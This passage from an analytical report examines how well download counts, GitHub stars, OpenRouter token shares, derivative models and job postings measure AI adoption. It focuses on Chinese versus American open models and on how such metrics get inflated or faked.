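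A list that keeps growing would help with the shortage. dlscience (2026) released OpenConjecture, a dataset of 890 conjectures taken from arXiv papers posted between 2 February and 17 March 2026, with plans for weekly updates. An analyst could measure what share of each month's conjectures somebody resolves within a year. Most will be far less important than Binder's top 100. AI can also write conjectures, so their average difficulty could drift. To check, the analyst could give the same older AI model a sample from each month and see whether its success rate changes.

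## Model downloads as a measure of who uses open models

A model download happens when a person or program fetches the AI model itself, so downloads seem closer to a direct measure of use than commits and papers, which people sometimes make with AI's help. Hugging Face, a website that hosts most open-weight models in roughly the way GitHub hosts code, publishes a download count for each one.

Public download counts don't show who downloaded a model or where they were. When analysts say that China leads in downloads, they mean that models made by organizations based in China are downloaded the most.

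### What Hugging Face counts as a download

A large model can consist of dozens of files, so counting every file request would turn one download into dozens. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site avoids this by counting only requests for certain "query files", which it chooses for each type of model. The usual one is config.json, a small file that describes the model's structure.

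*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), the most detailed public analysis of language model downloads, defines a download as any request to the server that hosts model files. This definition is too broad, because a program that fetches a model's weights (its trained parameters) but skips the query file usually adds nothing to Hugging Face's download counter. A model without a recognized query file can appear entirely unused, according to the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* The error in the definition doesn't affect Lambert and Brand's figures, which come from the same counter.

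The rule also counts HEAD requests, which ask a server for information about a file without downloading it. Software can send one to check whether its saved copy is current. Each file in the GGUF format, which is popular for running models on personal computers, counts separately, so someone who copies a repository with 15 GGUF versions of one model adds 15 downloads.

Hugging Face counts repeated model downloads by the same user separately, according to its *Publisher Analytics*. A test script that loads a model 500 times a day therefore adds 500 downloads a day, and a publisher could use such a script to inflate a count. Hugging Face is stricter about datasets. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, all requests from one internet address within five minutes count as one download.

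Most downloads in the raw total are repeats. The blog post *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* counted 36.45 billion downloads for 50 accounts in October 2025. According to the post's summary, that is 80% of all downloads, which implies about 45 billion for the whole site. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's internal logs to count at most one download per user per day. That gave 2.2 billion downloads up to August 2025, about one-twentieth of the raw figure.

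The published totals can fall. In June 2026 a user reported in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026) that the "all-time" count for one model had dropped from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days, and that another model's count had fallen by 10.4%. A member of Hugging Face's team called this a known issue. Estimating new downloads by subtracting one day's total from the next would have given a negative number.

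### How Chinese models took the lead

Lambert and Brand's ATOM Report tracks about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. It excludes image generators and embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, mainly for search. Excluding them greatly affects the download totals. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's summer report, gives 1.55 billion downloads in seven months for one small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. That is more than all the Chinese language models in the ATOM Report together received in over two years.

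In March 2025, American models had 177 million cumulative downloads and Chinese models had 97 million. Chinese models took the lead in late July 2025, and in March 2026 they had 1.15 billion, compared with 723 million for American models. Most of the Chinese total comes from Qwen, a family of models from the technology company Alibaba.

These series combine two sources. Hugging Face supplied the download history of the leading developers up to 10 July 2025. Since early that month, the study's own program has recorded the download total for every public model each day. Sudden spikes were removed from the Hugging Face history but not from the daily totals.

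Their filter compares each day's downloads with the middle half of the model's daily counts. If that half runs from 10,000 to 14,000 downloads, its width is 4,000. In the usual form of this test, a multiplier of 2.5 flags any day above 14,000 + 2.5 × 4,000, or 24,000 downloads.

The join between the sources falls within weeks of when China took the lead. Because spikes count only after the join, recent growth looks faster than earlier growth, which favors the developers who have grown most recently. The report gives total downloads as over 3 billion in one place and 2.04 billion in another, without explaining the difference. If the filter removed the missing billion, and American and Chinese models had the same shares of it as of downloads up to March 2025 (52% and 29%), restoring it would cut China's lead from about 430 million to about 200 million and delay the crossover by several months.

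The evidence that Qwen leads now is much stronger than the evidence for when its lead began. In February 2026, Qwen had 153.6 million downloads, more than twice as many as eight other leading developers combined, and this comparison doesn't depend on the join.

Lambert and Brand assign each model to the country where its publisher has its headquarters. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by further training Meta's Llama, therefore counts as Chinese. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese account of the summer report, says most of the very large models American organizations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones. Those models would count as American under the headquarters rule.

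The authors also have a stake in the result. Both work on the ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models, and a growing Chinese lead strengthens its case. They do publish their list of tracked models, and counts by other people also put China ahead:

| Count | Period | China | United States | China's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues: all kinds of models, new ones only | August 2024–August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | 52% |
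| Hugging Face's spring report | February 2025–February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% | 53% |
| Lambert and Brand: language models | March 2025–March 2026 | 1,053 million | 546 million | 66% |

The 41% figure comes from Hugging Face (2026), and the corresponding American figure comes from daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*. China has a wide lead among language models but a narrow one when the count includes other kinds of models.

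In the first row, the two countries together account for only a third of downloads. More than half went to models from individuals and international online groups, many of whom repackage other people's models. Three such groups account for over 22% of downloads. Longpre and colleagues can also credit a repackaged model to its original developer, and they regard both methods as valid. In the second row, the two countries account for over three-quarters of downloads, so Hugging Face must have assigned credit differently.

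### The problem of small models

A model's size is its number of parameters, usually given in billions (B). Small models run on ordinary computers, and developers often load them just to check that their software works. They attract far more downloads than large models, regardless of how people rate their quality.

The Qwen3 series shows how much small models distort download comparisons between companies. Six of its 66 models, with 0.6B to 8B parameters, had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, compared with 32.8 million for all the tracked models from OpenAI, NVIDIA, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Several of those companies concentrate on very large models, which few people can run at home.

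Unlike Qwen, DeepSeek is strongest among the largest models. It accounts for 47% of tracked downloads of models above 250B parameters, the only size class in which Qwen doesn't have a clear lead. But models under 10B make up about 75% of all tracked downloads, so DeepSeek's large share of the biggest models adds little to its share of the total.

### The Relative Adoption Metric

Lambert and Brand's correction compares each model only with others of similar size and at the same age:

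RAM score = the model's downloads by a given day after release ÷ the tenth-highest count in its size class by the same day

The score compares models within seven size classes at seven checkpoints, from 7 to 365 days after release. The comparison group in each class comes from its 20 most-downloaded models. A score above 1 means the model is ahead of tenth place. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, scored 7 after a week because it had 166,000 downloads, compared with about 24,000 for tenth place in its class.

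Correcting downloads for model size can reverse a ranking. In the scores that Lambert (2026) published in January in *Relative Adoption Metric (RAM)*, the 3B model DeepSeek OCR had 4.3 million downloads after 30 days and a score of 7.5, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had 2.7 million downloads and a score of 18.

The later ATOM Report highlights two American models, GPT-OSS 120B and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which scored roughly 17 to 20. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM 4.7, scored below 1. The report takes this as a sign that American models are relatively popular. A few models are weak evidence for that, especially since Zhipu's newer GLM-5 reached 20 after 30 days. The scores show that some American releases did very well, but they don't show that China has lost its lead.

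A model can also score high because it has little competition in its size class. GPT-OSS 120B had 37.8 million downloads by late May 2026, while the second most downloaded model in its class had 6.1 million. Among models from 1B to 5B, 37.8 million downloads would not have reached the top ten.

Launch scores can also miss later growth. DeepSeek V3.2 had only 110,000 downloads after 30 days and stayed below tenth place at every checkpoint the report covers. By late May it had 16 million, the fourth-highest total in its class. Many people may have adopted it late, or automated systems may have started loading it, but download counts can't distinguish between the two.

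Scores from different editions aren't comparable. The January version divided by the median of the top ten, while the later version divides by tenth place. The median can't be lower than tenth place in the same group, so this change alone couldn't have lowered scores. But GPT-OSS 120B's first-week score fell from 43 to 19 because the comparison group also changed.

### Derivative models

People often adapt an open model for a new purpose and upload the result. These derivative models are better evidence of active use than downloads, because someone had to choose a base model and adapt it. Lambert and Brand find that China's share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Nearly all of that 70% was Qwen, which accounted for 69% of all new derivatives.

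Counts of derivative models are only partly independent of downloads as a check. Both records come from Hugging Face and are likely to favor small models, which are cheaper to adapt. Uploaders name the base model themselves, and some derivatives are only conversions to another format, which take little work. Lambert and Brand exclude these conversions and derivatives with five or fewer downloads, but they attribute an odd jump in June 2024 mostly to spam that got past the filter.

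Published totals of Qwen derivatives vary with the definition of a derivative. Constellation Research quotes 151,448 from Hugging Face's summer report, 2.6 times the number for Meta. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the autumn report, gives more than 170,000 by the end of November. Alibaba had already claimed over 300,000 in August. Different definitions can produce gaps this large. The spring report gave about 113,000 derivatives, but over 200,000 when every model with a Qwen tag was included.

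### Tokens served on OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a service that passes requests from software developers to hundreds of AI models. It records the tokens, or word fragments, that models process and generate, so its data measure how much the models are used. Among open models, Chinese models' share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026.

Token data provide a more independent check on downloads, because a different company records a different activity. They support the finding of a shift toward China but not the ranking of developers. In January 2026, DeepSeek had 31.1% of open-model tokens, and the phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2% with a model it had released the month before. Neither comes close to Qwen in downloads. Meta was still second in cumulative downloads, but its share of tokens had fallen from 37.4% to zero. Lambert and Brand say that all the available usage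 data correlate strongly with downloads, which seems true for countries but much less so for companies.

But Meta's zero means only that none of its models made the list, because OpenRouter provided data for just the ten most-used open models each month. If the tenth model had 2% of the tokens, a company with five models just below it could have nearly 10% and still appear to have none. The cutoff favors companies with one popular model over those whose usage is spread across many, such as Alibaba. It may also distort the national shares if models outside the top ten come from a different mix of countries.

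Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter. They argue that its selection of models and user base are limited, and that its figures overrepresent models that developers can't easily access elsewhere. For example, someone who uses only Claude can buy access directly from Anthropic and never appear in OpenRouter's data.

The more recent figures need the same caution. Open Source For You's *Alibaba’s Qwen Surpasses 3 Billion Downloads Globally* reports that Chinese models handled 34.25 trillion of the 69 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in one week of August 2026. That is about half, but the total includes closed models, so it doesn't mean China's share fell from 72.7%. 龙玥's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* cites Vercel, another service, as saying that open models handled almost a third of its AI requests in June. Neither share represents AI use as a whole.

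Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". To estimate the market, he also follows companies that run open models for paying customers.

### A few old models dominate

Downloads are highly concentrated. According to The AI Wire's summary, 1.5% of Hugging Face's models receive 99.2% of downloads, while 85.6% have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* examines the 3,000 most-downloaded models in July 2026. The top ten had 24.8% of the group's downloads and the top hundred had 53.4%.

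Hugging Face's spring report says that the top 200 models account for 49.6% of all downloads. This seems to misread Longpre and colleagues, who give that percentage for 2,875 models, the combined list of the top 200 from each of 265 weeks. About half of downloads still go to well under 1% of models, but the number of models is about 14 times what the report says.

The most-downloaded models are mostly old. In the summer report, none of the top 25 was from 2026, and 13 were from 2022. Only one of the 25 was also among the 25 models with the most likes, which users give to models they find interesting. Old models are still downloaded often, partly because software loads them automatically. Longpre and colleagues mention vLLM, a program for running language models, which loads the small model OPT-125M whenever its developers test a change.

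To remove some of this traffic, the study counts a download only if it comes within a year of the model's creation. The rule is suitable for measuring what people are adopting now, but it also drops real use of older models. For example, new downloads by a company that has relied on the same search model since 2022 would no longer be counted.

With this filter, concentration fell for several years as individuals and online communities began to publish models, then rose again in 2025. DeepSeek and Qwen accounted for 14% of downloads in the most recent year. Model size shows a similar divide between a few heavy users and everyone else. The mean size of downloaded models grew from 0.8B parameters in 2023 to 20.8B in 2025, while the median rose only from 0.33B to 0.41B.

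### Coding agents as users

Coding agents now use Hugging Face to search for models, upload data and start training runs. The company publishes a dataset with each agent's share of agent requests. It covers only requests made through Hugging Face's own Python library, which adds the agent's name to them.

| Month in 2026 | Claude Code | Unnamed agents | Claude Code's share among named agents |
|---|---|---|---|
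| April | 67.8% | 4.5% | 71% |
| May | 6.4% | 59.8% | 16% |
| June | 23.9% | 37.7% | 38% |
| July | 44.4% | almost 25% | about 59% |

A change in labeling is a more likely explanation for these swings than The AI Wire's view that the market has no dominant product. Between April and May, Claude Code's share fell by 61 percentage points and the unnamed share rose by 55, so much of Claude Code's traffic may have lost its label. Hugging Face advises against comparisons with April, when it was still introducing the system.

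The dataset also gives each agent's share of users, which can be compared with its share of requests to show how intensively people use it. In May, the command-line version of Cursor had 15.4% of requests but 7.0% of users. Google's Antigravity had 1.7% of requests and 6.8% of users, so its users made far fewer requests on average than Cursor's.

Because the dataset contains only shares, it can't show how many downloads come from agents. Hugging Face mentions tens of millions of identified agent requests of every kind from April to early July. Friedman's figures imply about 2.8 billion downloads for the top 3,000 models, apparently over a single month, so the agent requests would equal at most a few percent of one month's downloads. The true number of agent requests is higher, since agents can also contact the site without the library. An agent may also write a program that keeps downloading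 a model every night after the agent has finished.

### What downloads miss

Closed models have no download counts, so a rise in open-model downloads could mean that people are switching from closed models or that they are using more of both.

Hugging Face also isn't the only source of open models. Chinese developers can use ModelScope, for example. In August 2026 Alibaba said that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. That figure covers every platform, but Fortune (2026) compared it with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, which cover only Hugging Face. eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* reports about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads on Hugging Face from January to July, which is five times Google's total rather than the roughly seven times that Fortune's comparison implies.

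Private copies are the hardest part to estimate. A company can download a model once and use it on its own servers for years. Cloud providers do the same for their customers, so one download may serve millions of people. Download counts probably miss more use of large models than of small ones, because most people reach large models through a provider. Repeated automatic requests also inflate the counts of small models. Unlike signed commits, downloads are therefore not a lower bound on use, because they can overstate the use of some models and understate the use of others.

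## Faked stars and inflated download counts

Automatic requests inflate download counts even when nobody means to mislead. Other popularity figures are too high because someone paid to raise them. Paid inflation mainly distorts comparisons between individual projects, while automation can distort the trend for a whole field.

### Who buys GitHub stars

GitHub shows each project's star count prominently but not how many people visit or use the project, so outsiders tend to judge by stars. Runa Capital, a venture capital firm, ranks fast-growing open-source start-ups by their growth in stars alone. It considers projects that start the period with at least 1,000 stars and converts quarterly growth into an annual rate:

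annual growth = (stars now ÷ stars one quarter ago)⁴ − 1

The fourth power magnifies small differences. A project that grows from 1,000 to 1,200 stars scores 107%, but adding 300 fake stars would raise its score to 406%. The firm chose stars partly because outsiders can verify the result, and it admits that every such metric has flaws.

Start-ups looking for investors therefore have a reason to buy stars. So do job applicants who want an impressive profile and criminals who want malware to look trustworthy.

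### Six million suspected fakes

He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2026), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 for fakes. Their detector, StarScout, looks for two patterns. One is an account that stars a single project, does at most one other thing there that day, and is never active again. The other is a group of at least 50 accounts and 10 projects in which each project gets stars from at least half of the accounts within 30 days. Facebook has used the same algorithm to find fake likes.

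Both patterns also match innocent people and projects. For example, some fake accounts appear to star famous projects as camouflage. The researchers therefore kept a project only if it had a month in which it received more than 50 suspected fake stars, making up over half of that month's stars, and if suspected fakes exceeded 10% of its all-time total. This reduced the count from 6.0 million suspected stars in 26,254 repositories to 3.81 million in 18,617, given by about 301,000 accounts.

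Nobody has a complete list of fake stars to test StarScout against, but it found 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts in a known malware campaign. Of all the repositories it identified, 90% had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. Of the accounts, 57% had disappeared, compared with 3.5% of a random sample.

These checks are convincing for malware, which GitHub tries to remove, but they are weaker evidence that StarScout is right about an AI start-up whose project is still online. Such a company might buy stars from more realistic accounts, which the detector could miss, or it might attract many newcomers whom the detector wrongly flags as fake.

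Fake-star campaigns grew in 2022 and surged in 2024. At the peak in July 2024, they involved 16.7% of the repositories that received at least 50 stars that month. But the 3.81 million fake stars are only about 1.2% of all the stars in the data.

Most of the deleted repositories had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues think they were probably malware. They examined 580 of the 1,783 repositories still online. AI projects made up 17% of these, second only to spam and phishing, and many were code for academic papers or products of start-ups. Scaling up the samples gives roughly 270 AI projects among all those still online, which is too few to affect estimates of interest in AI as a whole but enough to affect a list of the most popular AI tools. Of the 78 projects with campaigns that reached GitHub's trending page, 25 were AI-related.

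Any promotional benefit was small and brief. A 1% increase in a project's fake stars went with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after, followed by a slight decline. A 1% increase in real stars went with 0.36% more real stars the next month. These are correlations, and the later decline may have another cause, such as star buyers neglecting their projects.

### When real excitement looks fake

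Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, examined 15 software frameworks for building AI agents. They flagged a star if at least two of three things were true: the account was no more than a week old, its profile was empty, or the project received at least 50 stars in that hour. Three projects had more than 5% of their stars flagged:

| Project | Stars | From new accounts | From empty profiles | In busy hours | Flagged |
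|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 146,655 | 27.2% | 56.1% | 1.9% | 27.7% |
| AutoGPT | 182,405 | 2.6% | 27.6% | 60.7% | 16.8% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 19,699 | 1.3% | 25.3% | 23.5% | 5.9% |

AutoGPT gained 111,967 stars in April 2023, when demonstrations of it spread on social media. If empty profiles were equally common in busy and quiet hours, 16.8% of its stars (27.6% × 60.7%) would come from empty profiles during busy hours by coincidence, which is exactly the share the test flagged. The same calculation for OpenAI's project gives 5.9%, which also matches the flagged share. For these two projects, the test probably detected a rush of attention, and it adds no evidence that anyone bought stars.

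Langflow's pattern is harder to explain this way, because over a quarter of its stars came from accounts no more than a week old. Zhang and colleagues note that IBM's purchase of Langflow's parent company had drawn attention to the project. They say more evidence is needed to tell whether the stars came from a coordinated campaign or from real interest.

Real stars can mislead too. Langflow has more stars than LangChain, another framework, but fewer code contributors (707 compared with 5,362). The study therefore recommends counting contributors per 1,000 stars, which gives about 5 for Langflow, 9 for AutoGPT and 41 for LangChain.

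### Two experiments with fake popularity

Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, tested whether fake popularity attracts users. They randomly chose 100 of 622 Python packages that had appeared in late April 2023. Their acquaintances starred all 100, and they bought another 50 stars for each of 25 packages in that group. Relative to the untreated packages, the median star count rose by 19 for the 75 packages without bought stars and by 69 for the 25 with them. Over the following months, they found no detectable effect on downloads, code contributions or other activity.

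In the second experiment, a script downloaded each of 4,814 randomly chosen packages 100 times, which raised the median count from about 20 to about 100. A comparison group of 19,102 packages got no extra downloads. Again, the researchers found no increase in later downloads or GitHub activity.

Both manipulations were small, partly for ethical reasons. Fifty stars is a typical minimum order, and a commercial campaign can keep adding more. A few very popular packages make average downloads volatile, so the second experiment could reliably detect a rise in the average only if it exceeded about 83%. The test on medians was much more sensitive. So fake downloads did little for the typical package, but they could have helped a few packages a lot without the researchers noticing.

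The second experiment is also limited because developers would have had to look up download counts separately. The Python Package Index (PyPI), the main source of Python packages, doesn't display them, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*. The result is therefore weak evidence about sites that show the number next to each package or model.

The star experiment is compatible with the small benefit in He and colleagues' data. They estimate that giving 50 fake stars to a project that had none would add roughly one real star the next month if the project would otherwise gain two. An experiment with 25 such packages could easily miss an effect that small.

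Both experiments took place in 2023, before coding agents commonly chose packages for their users. In the journal version, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2026) warn that the threat may grow with larger manipulations and with agents, whose choices get less scrutiny. Researchers could test this without deceiving anyone by giving agents a choice of packages and varying the star counts they see.

### Inflated downloads of AI models

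Fake popularity has also reached Hugging Face. In May 2026, a repository that impersonated an OpenAI release and contained malware topped the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes these numbers as almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns that looked automatically generated.

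A ranking that included every new repository would have put the fake far ahead of Qwen3.5-4B, which had 166,000 downloads after a week. Lambert and Brand avoid this problem because they count only models on their own list. Someone could still inflate the downloads of a listed model.

### Inflation that nobody intended

npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, calls its download statistics "naïve by design". npm's *numeric precision matters* explains that the count includes every package file its servers deliver, whether to a person, a server that tests software, a mirror (a site that keeps copies) or a robot that analyzes every package. npm doesn't filter out robots because that would be difficult and never fully accurate, and because some packages exist mainly for automated use. Copies saved on users' computers push the count the other way, since reinstalling from one adds no download.

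Even a package with no users gets many automated downloads. Tenable's *Download pumping* reports tests in which each new version of such a package received between 136 and 158 downloads on average. One malicious package reached about 50,000 downloads in three days, mostly from automated systems.

Inflated download counts weaken a common way of excluding fake packages. Socket's *AI has taken over open source* argues that AI tools have changed how much software people publish since January 2026. It counts only packages with at least 100 weekly downloads, to leave out fake and abandoned ones. By Tenable's figures, a package with no users could pass that test if its publisher released one new version that week. New packages tend to have frequent releases, so the filter may let through more unused packages from recent months than from earlier years and exaggerate the growth.

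Errors in download counts also depend on a package's popularity. According to PyPI Stats, a site that publishes Python download figures, mirrors probably hide some downloads of common packages and inflate the counts of rare ones. When PyPI removed its public counts in 2013, about a quarter of downloads came from one known mirroring script, according to the announcement, *PyPI Download Counts*.

Popular packages can have bursts of downloads too. Amplifying's *npm downloads* shows that daily installs of OpenAI's coding agent Codex jumped from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million for the week of 30 April to 6 May 2026, then fell straight back. Amplifying attributes this to automated traffic around a release, which fits the sudden rise and fall, although npm's data don't identify the source.

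At almost the same time, Anthropic began recommending that people install Claude Code without npm, and its weekly npm downloads fell from about 13 million to 8 million. Before these changes, Claude Code had about twice as many weekly npm downloads as Codex. Comparing Codex's peak week of 130.5 million with Claude Code's new level would have put Codex ahead by about 16 to 1, but neither change shows that people had switched tools.

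Some automated downloads are worth counting, since software that runs automatically is still in use. In *Data deep dive #1*, Pedraza Jiménez and Osborne found that downloads of 40 popular Python data science libraries grew by about 2.4% a month in the 16 months before Claude Code's release and by more than 5.4% a month in the 16 months after. At those rates, downloads would rise by about 46% in the first period and more than double in the second.

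Coding agents may have caused much of this acceleration, because they write programs that use these libraries and often reinstall them. The study also found that week-to-week changes in the libraries' downloads increasingly matched changes in downloads of software for connecting to AI models, but holidays and automated tests could move both together. The growth is reasonable evidence of more computing activity, but poor evidence that the number of data scientists has doubled.

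### What happened when a metric paid

tea.xyz is a blockchain project that rewards open-source developers with cryptocurrency based on measures of their packages' use. By April 2024, researchers had found about 15,000 packages that people had published just to collect these rewards. By November 2025, the total was over 150,000, according to AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign*.

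The packages did nothing useful, and many depended on one another in circles, so other software seemed to need them. AWS found them by looking for copied code, predictable names, circular dependencies and files that linked packages to reward accounts. An analyst who counted new packages as a sign of AI-assisted programming would have included them.

The episode also matters for researchers who use dependencies to avoid the problems with downloads. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) prefers PageRank, which gives a package more weight when other important packages depend on it. An isolated ring of empty packages gains much less under PageRank than under a simple dependency count. But each package usually starts with a little weight, so a very large ring can still accumulate some.

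### Which traces are hardest to fake

Shen and Sood draw on signaling theory, which holds that a signal is informative if it is hard to produce without the quality it stands for. By that standard, the traces rank roughly as follows, from easiest to hardest to fake:

| Trace | What a fake requires |
|---|---|
| Download | An automated request |
| Commit or AI signature | A change or a line of text in one's own project |
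| Star or like | A click from an account |
| Package, dependency or derivative model | An upload, which software can automate |
| Job posting | An employer's account and often a fee, but no actual vacancy |
| Preprint | A plausible manuscript that gets past moderators |
| Tokens on a paid service | Payment for the computing |
| Change accepted by an established project | Approval from its maintainers |
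| Open problem with a computer-checked proof | A correct solution |

The order is a judgment, and the middle rows are close. AI is also making several of these traces easier to produce, especially preprints and code that maintainers will accept.

Whether people fake a metric depends as much on what they gain as on how hard it is to fake. Commits are easier to fake than stars, but few people gain anything from raising GitHub's total. They have more reason to inflate individual profiles. *Weaponizing the Commons* (2026), a classification of abuse on GitHub, includes false contributors and made-up profile statistics. Some people instead have a reason to lower counts of AI use. A programmer can easily delete an AI tool's signature, and a scientist can easily remove "delve" from a paper.

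### Defenses

Outlier filters remove sudden bursts, but they miss slow, steady inflation and can delete real surges of interest, such as the rush to AutoGPT. A spike also distorts a mean more than a median. If the peak week for Codex installs falls among three ordinary weeks of 6 million each, the four-week mean is 37 million, while the median is 6 million. Amplifying uses a four-week mean but leaves out the spike.

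Checking accounts works for stars because each star comes from a user. He et al. suggest that GitHub give more weight to stars from active accounts or from developers who use the project. Shen and Sood also propose showing when the stars arrived and how many came from people with a substantial record of commits. But about 15% of the accounts in the fake-star campaigns that He et al. studied already had a realistic mix of activity, and coding agents make such a history easier to produce.

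Downloads often have no account attached, so analysts need a second source to check them. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracks package downloads for 3,854 programs that connect AI agents to outside tools. It compares them with usage counts from a separate service, Smithery. If someone inflated only the downloads, the two measures would not match, but they can also differ because the two services have different users.

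Signals that cost money to produce are harder to inflate for long. Faking a million downloads takes little more than bandwidth, but faking heavy use of a large model means paying for the computing. A company that runs its own model can still inflate its usage by buying access from itself, since most of the money comes back to it. Payments from unrelated customers are better evidence of demand.

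## Job postings as a measure of AI adoption

Economists use job ads to track AI adoption in ordinary companies, most of which never publish code or models. The ads are public, appear daily, come directly from employers and take more effort to fake than downloads. But they describe the people a company wants to hire, not what the company already does.

### How an ad becomes an AI job

Many of the US figures come from Lightcast, a company that sells labor market data. Its *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* explains that programs copy new ads from job boards and company websites, and have drawn on more than 220,000 sources over the years. Employers often post the same job in several places, so Lightcast discards up to 80% of what it collects as duplicates. It treats ads as the same job if the title, company and location match within 60 days. A company that advertises one job every day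 for a year therefore adds six postings to the data.

Software then looks for skills in each ad and finds 13 on average. It uses the surrounding words to decide, for example, whether "AWS" means Amazon Web Services or the American Welding Society. An ad counts as an AI job if it names at least one skill on Lightcast's list of AI skills. The company updates this list every year, according to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026). For 2026 it added 24 skills and a new group for agentic AI, bringing the list to more than 300 skills in ten groups, according to Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026*.

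A posting needs to list only one AI skill to be counted, so the count includes postings for engineers who train models and for marketers who should know how to use ChatGPT. Hatton and Lowney report in *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs* that AI occupations made up 0.3% of postings in the first quarter of 2026 and 7% of the AI adoption that Lightcast finds in job ads. The other 93% came from existing occupations that now list AI skills.

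### What a new list does to old years

Every month, Lightcast reruns its latest classifiers on all the ads it has collected. When it added the skill "Generative AI Agents" in January 2025, it could also find that skill in ads from earlier years. This avoids a sudden jump in the year its list of skills changes, but past values can change with every edition.

Estimates of the AI share of US job postings in 2024 differ between editions. Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2025* put the share at about 1.8%. A year later, Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* reported 2.5% for 2025, up 55% from the year before, which implies about 1.6% for 2024. An analyst who compared the figures as first published would calculate growth of about 40% instead of 55%.

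Adding skills can't lower the AI share of a fixed set of ads, so something else must have changed too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which publishes the Lightcast series, mentions data updates and revisions but doesn't give the effect of each. Lightcast has published more detail for other countries. It says new sources raised its estimated number of Belgian postings by 30% for 2024 and by 40% for 2025. That difference alone raises the ratio of 2025 to 2024 postings by almost 8%. The effect on Belgium's AI share depends on how often the added ads mention AI. Lightcast says year-to-year trends remain consistent with its earlier analyses.

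A list that follows employers' vocabulary is bound to show a rise, just as a list of marker words is. This probably mattered little in 2025, because the new agentic group appeared in only 0.23% of US postings. Even if none of those ads had named any other AI skill, removing them would lower the total from 2.56% to 2.33%, still well above 2024.

Applying a modern list of skills to old ads can produce strange results. CBS News' *Job listings looking for people with AI skills are rising fast* cites a Brookings Institution count, based on Lightcast data, of 3,780 postings with generative AI skills in 2010, twelve years before ChatGPT. One possible reason is that the generative AI group includes older technologies, as it does in the AI Index, where it includes text-to-speech software.

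Trends for single skills are also easy to misread. In the AI Index, all ten leading agent-related skills, including "ChatGPT" and "chatbot", appeared in more US postings in 2025 than in 2024. Hatton and Lowney write that postings mentioning those two decreased in 2025, but only their share of the postings with agent-related skills fell, because the number of such postings roughly quadrupled.

### Why the main series disagree

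The University of Maryland runs another count with LinkUp, a company that collects ads only from employers' own career pages. The university's *New Data Challenges AI Job Loss Narrative* (2026) covers 155 million US postings since 2018 and reports that AI jobs rose from 0.28% of the total in 2022 to 1.13% in 2025. The job site Indeed has a broader measure, the share of its ads that contain any AI-related keyword. This share reached 4.2% in December 2025, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the site's research department.

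| Series | What counts as an AI posting | Share of postings |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcast, AI occupations | The job itself is an AI occupation | 0.3% (early 2026) |
| University of Maryland and LinkUp | The job requires AI skills | 1.13% (2025) |
| Lightcast, in the AI Index | At least one skill on the list | 2.56% (2025) |
| Indeed | Any AI-related keyword | 4.2% (December 2025) |

The share of ads counted as AI-related rises as the definition gets broader, although the ads also come from different sources and dates. Handwerker's *Where Are the New AI Jobs?* describes the Maryland project as tracking postings that require AI skills, and the university attributes the rise since 2022 to demand for technical AI talent. The Maryland count may therefore leave out ads that Lightcast includes, such as one for a marketer who can use ChatGPT.

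The low share for 2022 means that Maryland's count wrongly included at most about 0.28% of ordinary ads that year, since more errors would have made the share higher.

The series also differ in growth, but much more in percentage terms than in percentage points. Between 2022 and 2025, Lightcast's share rose by 72% while Maryland's quadrupled. The 72% rise implies that Lightcast's share was about 1.5% in 2022. That is about 1.2 percentage points above Maryland's, compared with a gap of 1.4 points in 2025. Both series may have captured the same surge, with Lightcast also counting a fairly steady share of ads that Maryland leaves out. Those extra ads would make Lightcast's percentage growth look smaller, just as false alarms do in a detector of AI-written code.

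Maryland's starting figure of 0.28% for 2022 is uncertain, however. LinkUp's *AI Jobs* (2026) gives 34,272 AI postings out of 6,988,023 in the first quarter of that year, or 0.49%. The share would have had to average about 0.2% over the other three quarters to produce the annual figure. LinkUp doesn't explain the difference. The share a little more than doubled by 2025 if measured from 0.49%.

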